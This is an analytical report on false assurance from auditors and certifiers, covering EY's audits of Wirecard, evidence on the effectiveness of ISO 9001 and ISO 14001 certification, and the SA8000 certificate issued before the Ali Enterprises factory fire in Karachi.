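Wirecard's bookkeeping also made its business look bigger. In an example from EY's files, the total fees are 5, the partner's costs are 2 and the partner owes Wirecard the remaining 3. Wirecard recorded revenue of 5 and costs of 2, although it could receive at most 3. Rödl & Partner calculated that about 27% of Wirecard's 2015 revenue involved no movement of cash. The notes to the accounts did not mention this. Accounting rules allow a company to book the full fee if it controls the service and carries the main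 risks. EY's evidence that Wirecard met these conditions came largely from Wirecard's managers.

Wirecard later reported the collateral as cash in accounts that a trustee held for it in Asia. By the end, the supposed €1.9 billion equalled a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet, according to an AFP report on Boursorama. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the money. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the criminal trial said the court had found no sign that the partner business ever existed, as dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports.

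### How an auditor checks that cash exists

Cash is one of the easier assets to verify, because the bank knows the balance and has no reason to overstate it. The auditor chooses which accounts to check and sends the request to an address it found independently. The bank replies directly to the auditor with the account number, the holder's name, the balance and any restrictions on its use. The client authorises the bank to answer but never handles the request or the reply. If the bank doesn't reply, the auditor can visit the branch or watch someone log in to the account.

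Cash is harder for an auditor to confirm when a trustee holds it. The account is in the trustee's name, so the bank owes confidentiality to the trustee and may refuse to talk to the company's auditor. A letter from the trustee is evidence from outside the company, which auditors normally trust more than the company's own word. But the letter's reliability depends on the trustee, whom the company chose.

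An auditor in this position has alternatives to relying on the letter. It can require the trustee to let the bank answer, which a client with nothing to hide should also want. It can ask the client to move part of the money to an account the auditor can check. If both fail, it can issue a qualified opinion, which states a reservation, or give no opinion.

### What EY accepted

EY's auditors had studied the partner business closely and described its oddities at length. In March 2016 they explained how they understood it in a memorandum that ten experienced auditors wrote or signed off. To confirm Wirecard's role, EY questioned the partners on visits and had Wirecard's chief financial officer and head of accounting sign a statement agreeing with EY's description. In the files, Rödl & Partner found no contracts between the partners and their merchants or banks, and no correspondence showing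 Wirecard working for a merchant.

The memorandum also gives little evidence that the money was safe. Neither the partners nor their banks had any duty to keep it in a separate account. To satisfy themselves that a partner had not spent it, Wirecard's managers asked the partner's managers in meetings, of which they kept no formal record. They also relied on hearing of any trouble through industry gossip.

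The partners had also never needed the collateral. In its files for each year from 2015 to 2018, EY repeated the same sentence, that management had identified no liability risks. Partners who never suffer a loss have little reason to hold hundreds of millions of euros against losses, and Rödl & Partner listed this among the facts available to EY.

EY relied on letters for the trustee accounts. One, dated 2 December 2016, came from Citadelle, the trustee at the time. The committee asked about it because the administrator held a copy with visibly manipulated signatures. Rödl & Partner's *Addendum zu unserem Bericht vom 16. April 2021* (2021) reported that the letter had no account numbers, unlike earlier ones, and contained two other inconsistencies. Bank and trustee confirmations normally include account numbers. EY's staff could have seen this by opening the file in the PDF program on their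 own computers.

A second addendum covered the 2018 accounts. According to The Irish Times, EY appears to have checked the existence and amount of the partner revenue only indirectly, through letters from the partners and the trustee. Wirecard's data was not detailed enough to trace individual transactions, and EY did not fully audit the payment systems at Senjo and Al Alam. A person who had seen the main report told Bloomberg (*EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*) that EY had obtained its evidence from the company and not from neutral parties such as banks. *EY Under Fire for Wirecard Accounting* (Anderson, 2020), a trade note from the week after the collapse, reported that EY had failed to request bank statements.

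| Accounts for | What EY had | EY's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Contracts with the partners; a visit to Al Alam in March 2015 | Clean |
| 2015 | A memorandum resting largely on managers' statements; no merchant contracts | Clean |
| 2016 | A trustee's letter without account numbers; an open fraud inquiry | Clean |
| 2017 | The same fraud inquiry, which ended in 2018 | Clean |
| 2018 | Letters from the partners and the trustee; no full check of the partners' systems | Clean |
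| 2019 | Too little evidence for €1.9 billion | Refused |

In a passage quoted by the shareholder group European Investors, the committee of inquiry concluded that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures. The committee relied mainly on Wambach's work, so its finding and his count as one piece of evidence. The German audit regulator, APAS, ran its own investigation and published its conclusions in 2024. It criticised "serious" and "repeated" breaches of duty and "objectively incorrect" opinions, according to Euro2day's *Γερμανία*, a Greek account of reporting by the Financial Times (FT). It also found that EY's internal quality control had failed badly.

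### The warning from India

The 2016 audit is the most revealing because EY suspected fraud and threatened to act on it. At the end of 2015, Wirecard had bought Hermes, an Indian payments group, from a fund. A few months later, a partner at EY India told his German colleagues about a conversation with Hermes's chief financial officer. He said that senior Wirecard managers held stakes in the fund, which stood to receive up to €110 million more if Hermes met its targets, and that invented sales would help Hermes meet them. He also said that the chief financial officer had asked what "personal compensation" he would want for approving the sales. A second EY India partner supported his account.

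EY took this to Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees a German company's managers. Wirecard's chief financial officer offered to disclose his personal finances but withdrew the offer four days later, on 12 September 2016. The same day, the management board hired EY's forensic department to investigate, under the name Project Ring. The investigators were therefore working for managers whom the allegations might concern.

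The investigators spent months asking for transaction data. In February 2017 EY accepted that reliable data would not arrive in time and settled for a quicker procedure. On 16 March EY wrote to the chief financial officer that it lacked adequate proof of some revenue booked in 2015 and 2016. On 29 March it told the supervisory board that it would qualify its opinion unless it soon received evidence on more than twenty open questions.

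On 3 April Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, told its auditor, EY, that the company had made great progress and that the whistleblower's claims came mainly from a personal dislike between two people. He promised regular meetings so that EY could "sleep well". The next day the forensic team reported signs that someone had deliberately raised Hermes's profits. It had not yet interviewed anyone or read any emails for the other three allegations. EY gave a clean opinion on 5 April, the day before Wirecard's results press conference.

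EY documented arguments for discounting the forensic team's findings, but Rödl & Partner could not tell from the files what evidence, apart from managers' statements, EY had used to settle the open questions. EY had also asked senior staff to sign an extended written declaration, and one of the signatories was an accounting executive whom the whistleblower had accused. Under EY's own audit plan, statements from management carried less weight than outside evidence and needed support from it.

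The files do not establish why EY changed its mind. The deadline clearly mattered, and the prospect of losing the client may have too. Hermes had also been giving EY India consulting work, which EY's auditors mentioned when the chief financial officer claimed that relations there were bad. A qualified opinion about India would have warned investors three years before the collapse, though it would not by itself have exposed the missing cash in the trustee accounts.

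### Journalists, short sellers and BaFin

Outsiders were also asking questions, as is common in large frauds. AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), a dissenting opinion from the party whose member chaired the inquiry, dates the FT's first series on the company, "House of Wirecard", to April 2015. In 2016 a group called Zatarra Research accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. Its backers were short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them and profit if the price falls, so they had an incentive to investigate the company but also to exaggerate what they found.

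Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, focused on the second reason. According to the journalist Anton Landgraf, it investigated the people who wrote the Zatarra report, not the allegations. Wirecard's share price passed €190 in September 2018, and the company replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

On 30 January 2019 the FT alleged that Wirecard's subsidiaries in Singapore had backdated contracts and booked circular transactions. In February BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists. The government told the Bundestag that in March BaFin also demanded that Wirecard hand over the final report of the law firm it had hired to look into the claims. Wirecard replied that no formal report existed yet and sent a summary. Wirecard then corrected some errors in its 2018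 accounts, and EY did not object.

BaFin had a legal excuse for not examining the accounts, because the rules of the time gave the first examination to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel. BaFin could step in only if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work. The panel's examination was still running in April 2020. BTW Media reports that the EU's markets authority, ESMA, later found deficiencies in this system, which Germany has since replaced.

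BaFin penalised Wirecard once during these months. According to BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019), it fined the company in September 2019 for not publishing its half-year report for 2018 in full and on time. Prosecutors now describe the contents of that report as partly invented.

The FT contacted 34 companies that supposedly processed payments through one of the partners. EY's files contain no record of EY doing the same. Some of the companies' answers did not fit Wirecard's account of the business. After the FT published its findings in October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, to investigate.

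### What KPMG could and could not verify

After almost six months of work, KPMG had still not received the transaction data for 2016 to 2018, the contracts between partners and merchants, or statements and bank confirmations for the trustee accounts, according to its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020). Wirecard had no database of its own for at least the first two years, so KPMG needed the partners' help, which they had not given. Geoffrey Smith writes for Investing.com that Wirecard's management never signed the declaration of completeness that KPMG requested.

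KPMG received transaction data for December 2019, after Wirecard had moved the partner business onto its own platform. It had not finished examining the data when it issued its report. It warned that a single month could not support any conclusion about 2016 to 2018, or even the rest of 2019.

Within hours, Wirecard published its own reading of the report in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), announcing that "incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery has not been identified". KPMG had been unable to find out whether the revenue was real, and Wirecard presented this as a finding in its favour. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard claimed that the revenue for those years had stood up "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". As proof it listed contracts, invoices and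 balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, the kinds of documents that EY had been accepting.

KPMG had a forensic mandate and far more time for this one question than an annual audit allows, but it did not prove a fraud. It published a list of the evidence it had not seen, which made it very hard for EY to sign the 2019 accounts on the same basis as before. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said the documents were forged and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June Wirecard admitted that EY could not find sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion.

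### EY's defence

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate deception. In 2023 it expressed regret that "collusive fraud" had gone undetected, according to The Milsource's *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023). It told the FT that its auditors had worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith". The Munich court has seen sham contracts and forged account balances, and nobody in the trial disputes that people at Wirecard committed fraud on a scale of billions. An audit gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, and collusion between a client and outside companies is among the hardest things for an auditor to detect.

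This defence is stronger for some failures than for others. Forged letters and partners who lie during visits can deceive an honest auditor. If a corrupt bank employee had answered a direct request from EY with a false balance, few people would blame EY. But a forger who controls the trustee's letters does not control the bank, and EY's files contain no sign that EY checked with the bank directly before 2020.

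The other steps open to EY did not require it to detect a forgery either. It could have insisted on seeing the merchants' contracts and called a sample of merchants, as the FT did. It could also have asked why the trustee's letter no longer included account numbers, and withheld its opinion on the 2016 accounts until its own forensic team had read the emails. In each case EY either knew that evidence was missing or could see a defect in the evidence it had. Such defects look more obvious in hindsight, but EY had put its doubts about the 2016 accounts in writing at the time.

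EY's best counter-argument is that a qualified opinion could have sent a company under such scrutiny into crisis even if it was honest, and Wirecard would have blamed short sellers. That risk is a reason to be careful about accusing a client of fraud, but a weaker reason to give a clean opinion, since an auditor can say that it lacks evidence without alleging anything, as KPMG did.

### Penalties

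In April 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 for its audits of the 2016, 2017 and 2018 accounts. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, which include listed companies and banks. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that EY could still renew its existing contracts. APAS also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It did not decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). Most of the money in the civil cases depends on that question.

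The ban ran until March 2026. EY lost audit work because of it, and some large German clients had already left, but its German revenue still rose by 2.3% to about €2.7 billion in the year to June 2025. The fine equals about 0.02% of that revenue. dpa-AFX's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* adds that the insurer Allianz has decided to propose EY as its auditor for 2027. The damage to its reputation hurt EY, but much less than one would expect after Germany's largest postwar fraud if concern for their good name keeps auditors honest.

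### Who can sue an auditor in Germany

An audit client can sue its auditor for negligence because the two have a contract. At the time of the Wirecard audits, however, German law limited this liability to €4 million for each audit of a listed company. Five negligent audits, from 2014 to 2018, would therefore have cost EY at most €20 million. The limit does not apply to intentional breaches. Parliament raised it in 2021, but the increase does not cover these audits.

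Jaffé, the insolvency administrator, now holds Wirecard's claims and seeks €1.5 billion from EY. To prepare his case, he sued for access to EY's files. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, largely sided with him, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. The court reasoned that anyone who works on another's behalf must by law account for the work, and that Wirecard's right to this information had passed to Jaffé. EY must open its files for the audits of 2016 to 2019 and for Project Ring, and must answer certain questions about the 2016 audit.

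A lower court had let EY withhold internal working papers and notes of personal impressions. The Federal Court overturned this because EY had not explained why it needed to withhold those particular documents. The administrator's requests for the 2014 and 2015 files failed because he had made them too late. The ruling does not establish that EY owes damages, but the files could help show what EY's auditors knew when they signed, which matters for proving intent.

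Shareholders are in a weaker position, since they have no contract with the auditor. Thousands of them had hoped to settle the main questions together in a test case, a German procedure that lets one court decide issues common to many suits over false information given to the capital market. Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) describes how a Bavarian court excluded EY from the test case in February 2025, on the ground that the audited company, not the auditor, informs the market when it publishes the auditor's opinion with its accounts.

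The Federal Court confirmed this in October 2026 and rejected the appeals of the lead claimant and 1,076 others, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*. The result is awkward, since investors rely on a clean opinion precisely because it comes from outside the company, yet the test case counted only the company's own statements as information given to them. The law now covers auditors' opinions, but the Wirecard claims fall under the version in force until July 2024.

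Investors can still sue individually. In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the claimants' lawyers welcomed the ruling because the courts can now resume the suits they had suspended for the test case. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file suit. The lawyers expect to conclude all the cases in 2027, though they have an interest in sounding confident. Radomsky, by contrast, argued in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* that the courts had sharply reduced shareholders' hopes.

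The main obstacle for shareholders is the need to prove intent. The Federal Court indicated that EY is liable to them only if it harmed them intentionally and in a way that offends public policy. Even gross carelessness is not enough. German courts have sometimes inferred such intent when an expert recklessly vouched for facts without any real basis, and the claimants' lawyers think the evidence against EY meets this test. The 2016 audit probably supports their case best, because EY recorded what evidence it lacked. The audit may also help EY, which can argue that auditors who wanted to harm investors would hardly have warned the supervisory board.

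American investors dropped their proposed class action in November 2025, including the claims against EY's German firm, and told the court there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025).

### The criminal trial

Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers. Prosecutors say the three invented revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and estimate the damage at €3 billion. Oliver Bellenhaus, a defendant who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confirmed the prosecutors' main allegations and called the figures in the accounts "synthetic fictions".

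Braun denies the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that others, above all the fugitive former chief operating officer Jan Marsalek, diverted its profits without his knowledge. He points out that most of his fortune was in Wirecard shares. The presiding judge has called this account inconsistent, but no document has emerged that proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, and the chat messages on his phone were gone by the time he handed it to prosecutors.

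The prosecution was due to begin its closing speech on 10 December 2026. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026), the court planned as of early December to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, but the date could still slip.

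## ISO certificates for quality and environmental management

Wirecard's auditor had to establish whether a bank held €1.9 billion. A certifier who assesses a firm against a management standard has to establish whether the firm has a sensible way of running its work and follows it, which is a vaguer question. The two most widely used management standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Both come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva body whose members are national standards institutes.

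GlobalSTD's infographic *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates, covering 2.3 million sites, and 676,232 ISO 14001 certificates. It gives 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates for 2023, which would mean growth of 76% in a year. Most of that increase probably comes from differences in reporting rather than new certificates. ISO warned in *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) that its totals fluctuate because some certifiers report their numbers one year and not the next.

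### What the standards require

ISO 9001 requires a firm to find out what its customers and the law demand of its product, and to choose its own quality policy and measurable objectives. The firm must assign responsibilities, train its staff, control production and suppliers, and keep records. If a product is faulty, the firm must deal with it, and look for the cause and correct that. It must also audit itself, and its top managers must review the results.

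ISO 14001 applies the same scheme to the environment. The firm lists the ways its activities affect air, water and land, identifies the laws that apply, sets objectives and monitors its progress. ISO has since reused the format for other subjects, including information security (ISO 27001) and the management of AI (ISO 42001).

Neither standard sets a level of performance. ISO 9001 has no maximum defect rate and ISO 14001 has no emission limit. Suppose two factories make the same paint. The first emits 100 tonnes of solvent a year, has a written objective of 98 tonnes, measures its emissions and investigates when it misses the target. The second emits 20 tonnes and has no written system. Only the first can earn an ISO 14001 certificate. A certifier who approves it has made no mistake, but a customer who relied on the certificate to find the cleaner supplier would choose the wrong factory.

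An ISO 9001 auditor checks that a firm has a procedure for deciding what a good product is and for testing it, but nobody from the certifier tests the product. The standard also obliges the firm to meet its customers' requirements and act on complaints, so it is an exaggeration to say, as an old joke among quality managers does, that a maker of concrete life jackets could be certified as long as it made every jacket the same way. According to *ISO 14001 certification still relevant*, in the trade publication Trellis, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO 14001 guarantees good products or a commitment to better environmental performance.

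Similarly, a firm with a poor record of complying with the law can get ISO 14001 certification and keep it without showing that its compliance has improved. As Potoski and Prakash explain in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the firm only has to commit to improving, and its management system counts as evidence of that commitment.

This design makes sense because a standard meant for foundries, hospitals and law firms alike cannot set a single acceptable defect rate, and a fixed emission limit would be too lax for some plants and impossible for others. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of setting up and auditing an ISO 14001 system at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site, and the managers they interviewed at three certified plants all complained about the paperwork. A certified firm has therefore made some effort, although the certificate does not show what it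 did.

### Who approves whom

ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone, and it doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. People still speak of "ISO certificates", which the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) described as perhaps "a tiny unintentional misrepresentation" in *Self certification is not a real thing*.

The certificates come from certification bodies, most of them private companies that compete for clients. A firm that wants a certificate asks several of them for quotes, chooses one and pays it. The certifier may have accreditation from a national accreditation body, which assesses it against the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, reads some of its files and watches some of its audits. National bodies recognise one another's work through an international network, which the IAF ran until a new organisation, Global ACI, took over.

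Accreditation is optional. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 but lets them decide whether to have anyone verify that they do. An unaccredited certifier can therefore issue a certificate that looks much like any other, and the IAF considers such certificates of questionable value. Customers can look up a certificate in the IAF CertSearch database, which includes only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. A search there should expose a forged or unaccredited certificate, but it can't show whether the firm follows its own procedures.

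The client-pays model thus applies at two levels, since the firm pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body. The second payment is probably less harmful, at least in the European Union, where the law allows each country only one accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete. Certifiers there can't easily shop around for a lenient one. But an accreditation body sees only a small share of a certifier's audits, and much of what it examines is the certifier's own paperwork.

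The rules for accredited certifiers address some of the conflicts of interest that damaged auditors. A certifier may not sell a client advice on building the system it will then assess, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. But a disappointed client can still switch to another certifier. Many firms also prepare by hiring an outside consultant, who writes the documents and knows from experience what certifiers ask to see.

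### The audit cycle

A certificate normally lasts three years. The first audit has two stages, followed by shorter surveillance visits and then a renewal audit. The accreditors' common guidelines set a starting figure for audit time, based mainly on the number of staff, and the certifier adjusts it for the complexity of the work. For ISO 9001 and a firm with 100 staff, the figures are roughly as follows.

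| Step | When | What the auditor does | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before the first certificate | Reads the documents and checks that the firm has audited itself and is ready for a visit | 7, including stage 2 |
| Stage 2 | Weeks or months later | Visits the site, interviews staff, watches work and samples records | See stage 1 |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year | Samples part of the system and checks that the firm has corrected earlier faults | 2 to 3 a year |
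| Renewal | Before the three years are up | Reassesses the whole system | 4 to 5 |

The auditor classes each fault as minor or major. One gauge with an overdue calibration is a minor fault, and the firm can usually keep or obtain its certificate by submitting a plan to correct it. The absence of any calibration routine is a major fault, which blocks the certificate until the firm has corrected it. A firm that does badly in its first audit therefore tends to correct the faults and gain approval later. Outsiders see only the approval, because the audit report stays between the certifier and the client unless the client shares it.

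Over a three-year cycle, the first audit and the two surveillance visits that normally follow it take about 12 auditor-days at the firm in the example, while its staff work around 66,000 days. So auditors have to sample, and how they sample determines whether they check form or substance. The rules allow an auditor to ask for ten complaint files and confirm that someone filled in each one, but this checks form, and a clerk can pass by completing the files the week before. The rules also allow the auditor to ask a machine operator what she does with a part that is out of tolerance and then look in the scrap bin, which is much closer to checking substance.

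Auditors also usually announce their visits in advance. This is practical because the people they need will be there and the records will be ready, but it also gives the client time to tidy up, so the auditor sees the firm in better order than usual.

Researchers counted about 60,000 firms a year withdrawing from ISO 9001, roughly 18% of those due to renew. Some presumably lost a customer who had insisted on the certificate, and others may have found that it brought them no benefit.

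### Evidence of symbolic certification

The Canadian management scholar Olivier Boiral has given the most detailed descriptions of symbolic certification, the gap between paper and practice that Meyer and Rowan predicted. For *ISO 9000* (2003), on the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, he interviewed managers and employees inside certified organisations and sorted them by attitude. Some were enthusiasts, some openly dissented, and others complied ceremonially, keeping up the documents without believing that they improved the work.

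Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine certified organisations and found a similar gap in environmental management. The documents were in order, but many employees had little to do with the system, and attention to it rose as an audit approached. In a later paper he compared ISO certificates to university degrees, with firms cramming for audits as students do for exams. The comparison also fits because both show that the holder once passed, but very little about what the holder has kept up since.

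These interviews show how symbolic certification happens, but not how common it is. The nine organisations agreed to let a researcher in, so they are not a random sample, and nine would be too few to estimate a rate anyway. People who resent the paperwork may also be more willing to talk to a researcher about it.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked whether certified plants that apply ISO 14001 thoroughly pollute less than certified plants that don't. They measured the quality of each plant's implementation, not just whether it was certified, and related it to the plant's environmental performance. Plants that applied the standard thoroughly performed better. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, plants that had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly from plants without a certificate.

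If that holds generally, it would help explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree so much. Whether a study finds a benefit would depend on how thoroughly the plants in its sample apply the standard, although they all hold the same certificate. However, plants choose how thoroughly to apply it, and a plant with capable managers would probably have a better system and lower emissions even without the standard. The comparison therefore shows that some certificate holders do no better than uncertified plants, but it is less clear that a thorough system made the others better.

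Customers appear to influence how well certified firms implement the standards. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified firms in China and found that the quality of implementation depended on customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored the firm, and the penalties the firm expected from them. The certifiers were the same for careful and careless customers, so something other than the audit was determining the quality of implementation.

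### Does certification change what plants do?

The best-known evidence in favour of ISO 14001 is about compliance with the law. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants that were large enough sources of air pollution to face regular federal and state oversight. Of these, 151 (4%) were certified by the end of 2001. The researchers calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking clean air rules. This is a better measure than most in this literature because government officials recorded it, rather than the plant or its certifier.

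Plants choose whether to seek a certificate, which makes the effect of certification hard to measure. Potoski and Prakash first modelled that choice. Plants that had always obeyed the rules in 1995 and 1996 had about a 1% chance of becoming certified, as did plants that had never obeyed them. Plants that had been in breach about half the time were the most likely to become certified, at 1.8%. Frequent inspections and better-educated neighbours also raised the chance. Potoski and Prakash then estimated how certification affected later compliance, adjusting for each plant's history and for the unobserved factors that their first model implied.

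They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Their standard error implies a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points.

The simple averages give a very different impression. According to the paper, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%. The paper may have swapped these figures by mistake, in which case certified plants were in breach slightly more often. It also gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 plants, which is impossible if the 96% without certificates averaged 12.5%, but fits if they averaged 11.4%. Either way, a customer who knew only that a plant had a certificate could tell almost nothing about whether it obeyed the law.

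Certification can have a large effect even when certified and uncertified plants differ little on average. Suppose the plants that sought certificates would otherwise have been in breach 19% of the time, and building a management system cut this to 12%, about the same as other plants. The effect matters for whether a plant should get a certificate, while the average difference matters for whether a buyer should trust one.

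The estimate of 7 points depends heavily on the adjustment for selection. To separate the effect of joining from the choice to join, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to join. They argued that clean air law mostly prescribes equipment and record-keeping, not tonnages. The assumption is debatable, since heavy emitters probably have more equipment that can break the rules. The result did not depend on it, but without it the method relies on an assumption about the distribution of unobserved factors. Potoski and Prakash also lacked data on other voluntary schemes the plants had joined, and acknowledge that those schemes may explain some of the effect.

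They suggest the certificate could work in two ways. Some plants break rules because they don't know them, and compiling a list of applicable laws fixes this. Others break rules deliberately, and an outside auditor makes this harder to hide. Some other schemes did worse. King and Lenox (2000) found no improvement in emissions among members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own environmental management programme. This comparison is only suggestive, because the industries and the measures also differ.

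*The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a later book by Prakash and Potoski, found that ISO 14001 members on average also pollute less, and that the value of the standard's reputation varies with a country's policies and economy. The plants in the first study all faced government inspectors who could fine them, and the researchers did not claim that certification would work if the law were weaker. The study's results may therefore not apply in countries where private certificates substitute for government inspections that never happen.

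### Who seeks a certificate

Plants have commercial reasons to certify that have little to do with performance. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) proposes that firms use certified management standards to reassure business partners who know little about them or fear that they will take advantage of them. Distant buyers need more of this reassurance because they cannot easily visit the factory. Consistent with this, the paper found that plants were more likely to certify to ISO 14001 when their buyers were distant or foreign.

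Buyers who can't see a plant are thus the most likely to receive a certificate from it and the least able to notice if the certificate is symbolic. A firm with something to hide has the same motive to reassure them as an honest one. The study shows only that demand for certificates is strongest where they are hardest to check against other information, not that firms with something to hide certify more often.

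The most favourable large study of ISO 9001 is *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), in which Levine and Toffel compared adopters of the standard with non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings than the surviving non-adopters. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

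Matching controls for differences the researchers could see, such as industry and size, but not for things the managers knew and the data did not show. Suppose a parts maker has just won a contract with a carmaker that buys only from certified suppliers. The firm gets its certificate, hires staff and grows. Certification helped the firm, because the contract that caused the growth required it. But the growth doesn't show that the firm's parts improved, or that other firms would grow as much by getting certified. If all the carmaker's potential suppliers held certificates, certification would no longer give any of them an advantage.

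The result on injuries is the most informative because gaining new customers explains higher sales but not a safer workplace. Adopters made only small gains in safety, where the standard would have had to change the work itself.

### The standard, the auditor and the reader

None of this research measures how often ISO certificates are false passes, because it relies on interviews, surveys and government records of plants that volunteered rather than on repeat audits. We can still ask what problems would remain if each part of the arrangement worked as intended.

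If every certifier were perfect, a certificate would guarantee that a firm had a management system and used it every day. Symbolic certificates would disappear, because ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 both require a firm to follow its procedures, and a certificate for a system that exists only on paper is a false pass. But the paint factory that emits 100 tonnes would keep its certificate, and a buyer who wanted few defects, low emissions or a clean legal record would still have to check for these another way. Most of the gap between what buyers commonly want to know and what they learn from a certificate is therefore due to the scope of the standard.

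The certifier's share of the problem is smaller but more serious, because it involves certificates issued to firms that do not meet the standard. The weak implementers in Aravind and Christmann's study passed the same kind of audit as the strong ones and received the same certificate. Short, announced visits and clients' freedom to change certifier explain much of this. Stricter audits may not pay for themselves, since a longer visit costs the client more and most of the client's customers never ask how long it lasted.

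The remaining share belongs to readers of the certificates, and it would be the easiest to reduce. The nine American regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed regarded ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. One of them, Jeff Smoller of Wisconsin, called it the "gold standard" among schemes of its type but added that very few regulators would give certified plants "an auto pass". A purchasing department that accepts a certificate as proof of quality trusts it more than those officials would. It could ask the supplier for the audit report and its list of faults, or for defect rates that its own staff can check against deliveries. A supplier whose system works already has the figures, because ISO 9001 requires it to measure its performance.

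## Safety certificates before a factory fire and a dam collapse

Two safety approvals came shortly before disasters that together killed more than 500 people. In August 2012 a certifier approved a clothing factory in Karachi, three weeks before a fire in which workers died behind locked doors. In September 2018 engineers declared a Brazilian dam stable, although their own messages expressed doubts about it, and it collapsed four months later. Safety certificates often concern things that an inspector can test directly, such as whether an exit opens or whether a dam can bear its load. A false pass should therefore be harder to give by accident than in an ISO audit, which assesses a way of working.

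### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in the Baldia Town district of Karachi, and the German discount chain KiK was one of its customers. A fire at its factory on 11 September 2012 killed more than 250 people. The factory had been certified on 20 August under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The standard covers nine areas, including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.

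Several organisations shared responsibility for the certificate. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit that gets much of its money from corporations, writes the standard. A sister body, SAAS, accredits the certifiers. RINA, a certification company in Genoa, issued the certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups that has supported the victims' families, RINA had subcontracted the audit. Pakistan Today reported that two inspectors visited the factory. According to SAI's *Q & A* (2012) on the fire, RINA informed SAAS of the certificate and SAAS then opened an investigation.

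Many of the dead were behind locked exit doors. The labour campaigner Karamat Ali claimed in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* that the owners had sealed the exits and windows and stored chemicals in the basement. One survivor told Clean Clothes Campaign that he had jumped 30 to 40 feet from a window and broken his leg. Another man, who had worked there for five years, said the factory put up fire extinguishers only when auditors came. The campaign collected these accounts while seeking compensation, so they are not neutral evidence, but managers who know the date of a visit could easily hide a hazard this way.

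RINA says that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken after the fire show substantially different conditions. Some hazards may have appeared after the audit, since a guard can lock a door or take down an extinguisher in minutes. But this defence does not show that the certificate was reliable. If RINA is right, a document meant to assure buyers for three years was wrong within weeks without RINA knowing. Otherwise, the inspectors missed hazards that they could have found by walking round the building and trying the doors.

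KiK had commissioned its own checks. In a reply on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said an independent firm had audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. The audit reports would look the same whether the factory had corrected its faults after each visit or had learned what the auditors looked for.

### Arson and the locked exits

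In September 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi sentenced two men to death for starting the fire, which prosecutors linked to the owners' refusal to pay extortion money. A labour auditor could not be expected to foresee arson, but the verdict does not excuse the certifier's failure to notice that workers could not get out. Fire safety rules require open exits whatever the cause of a fire.

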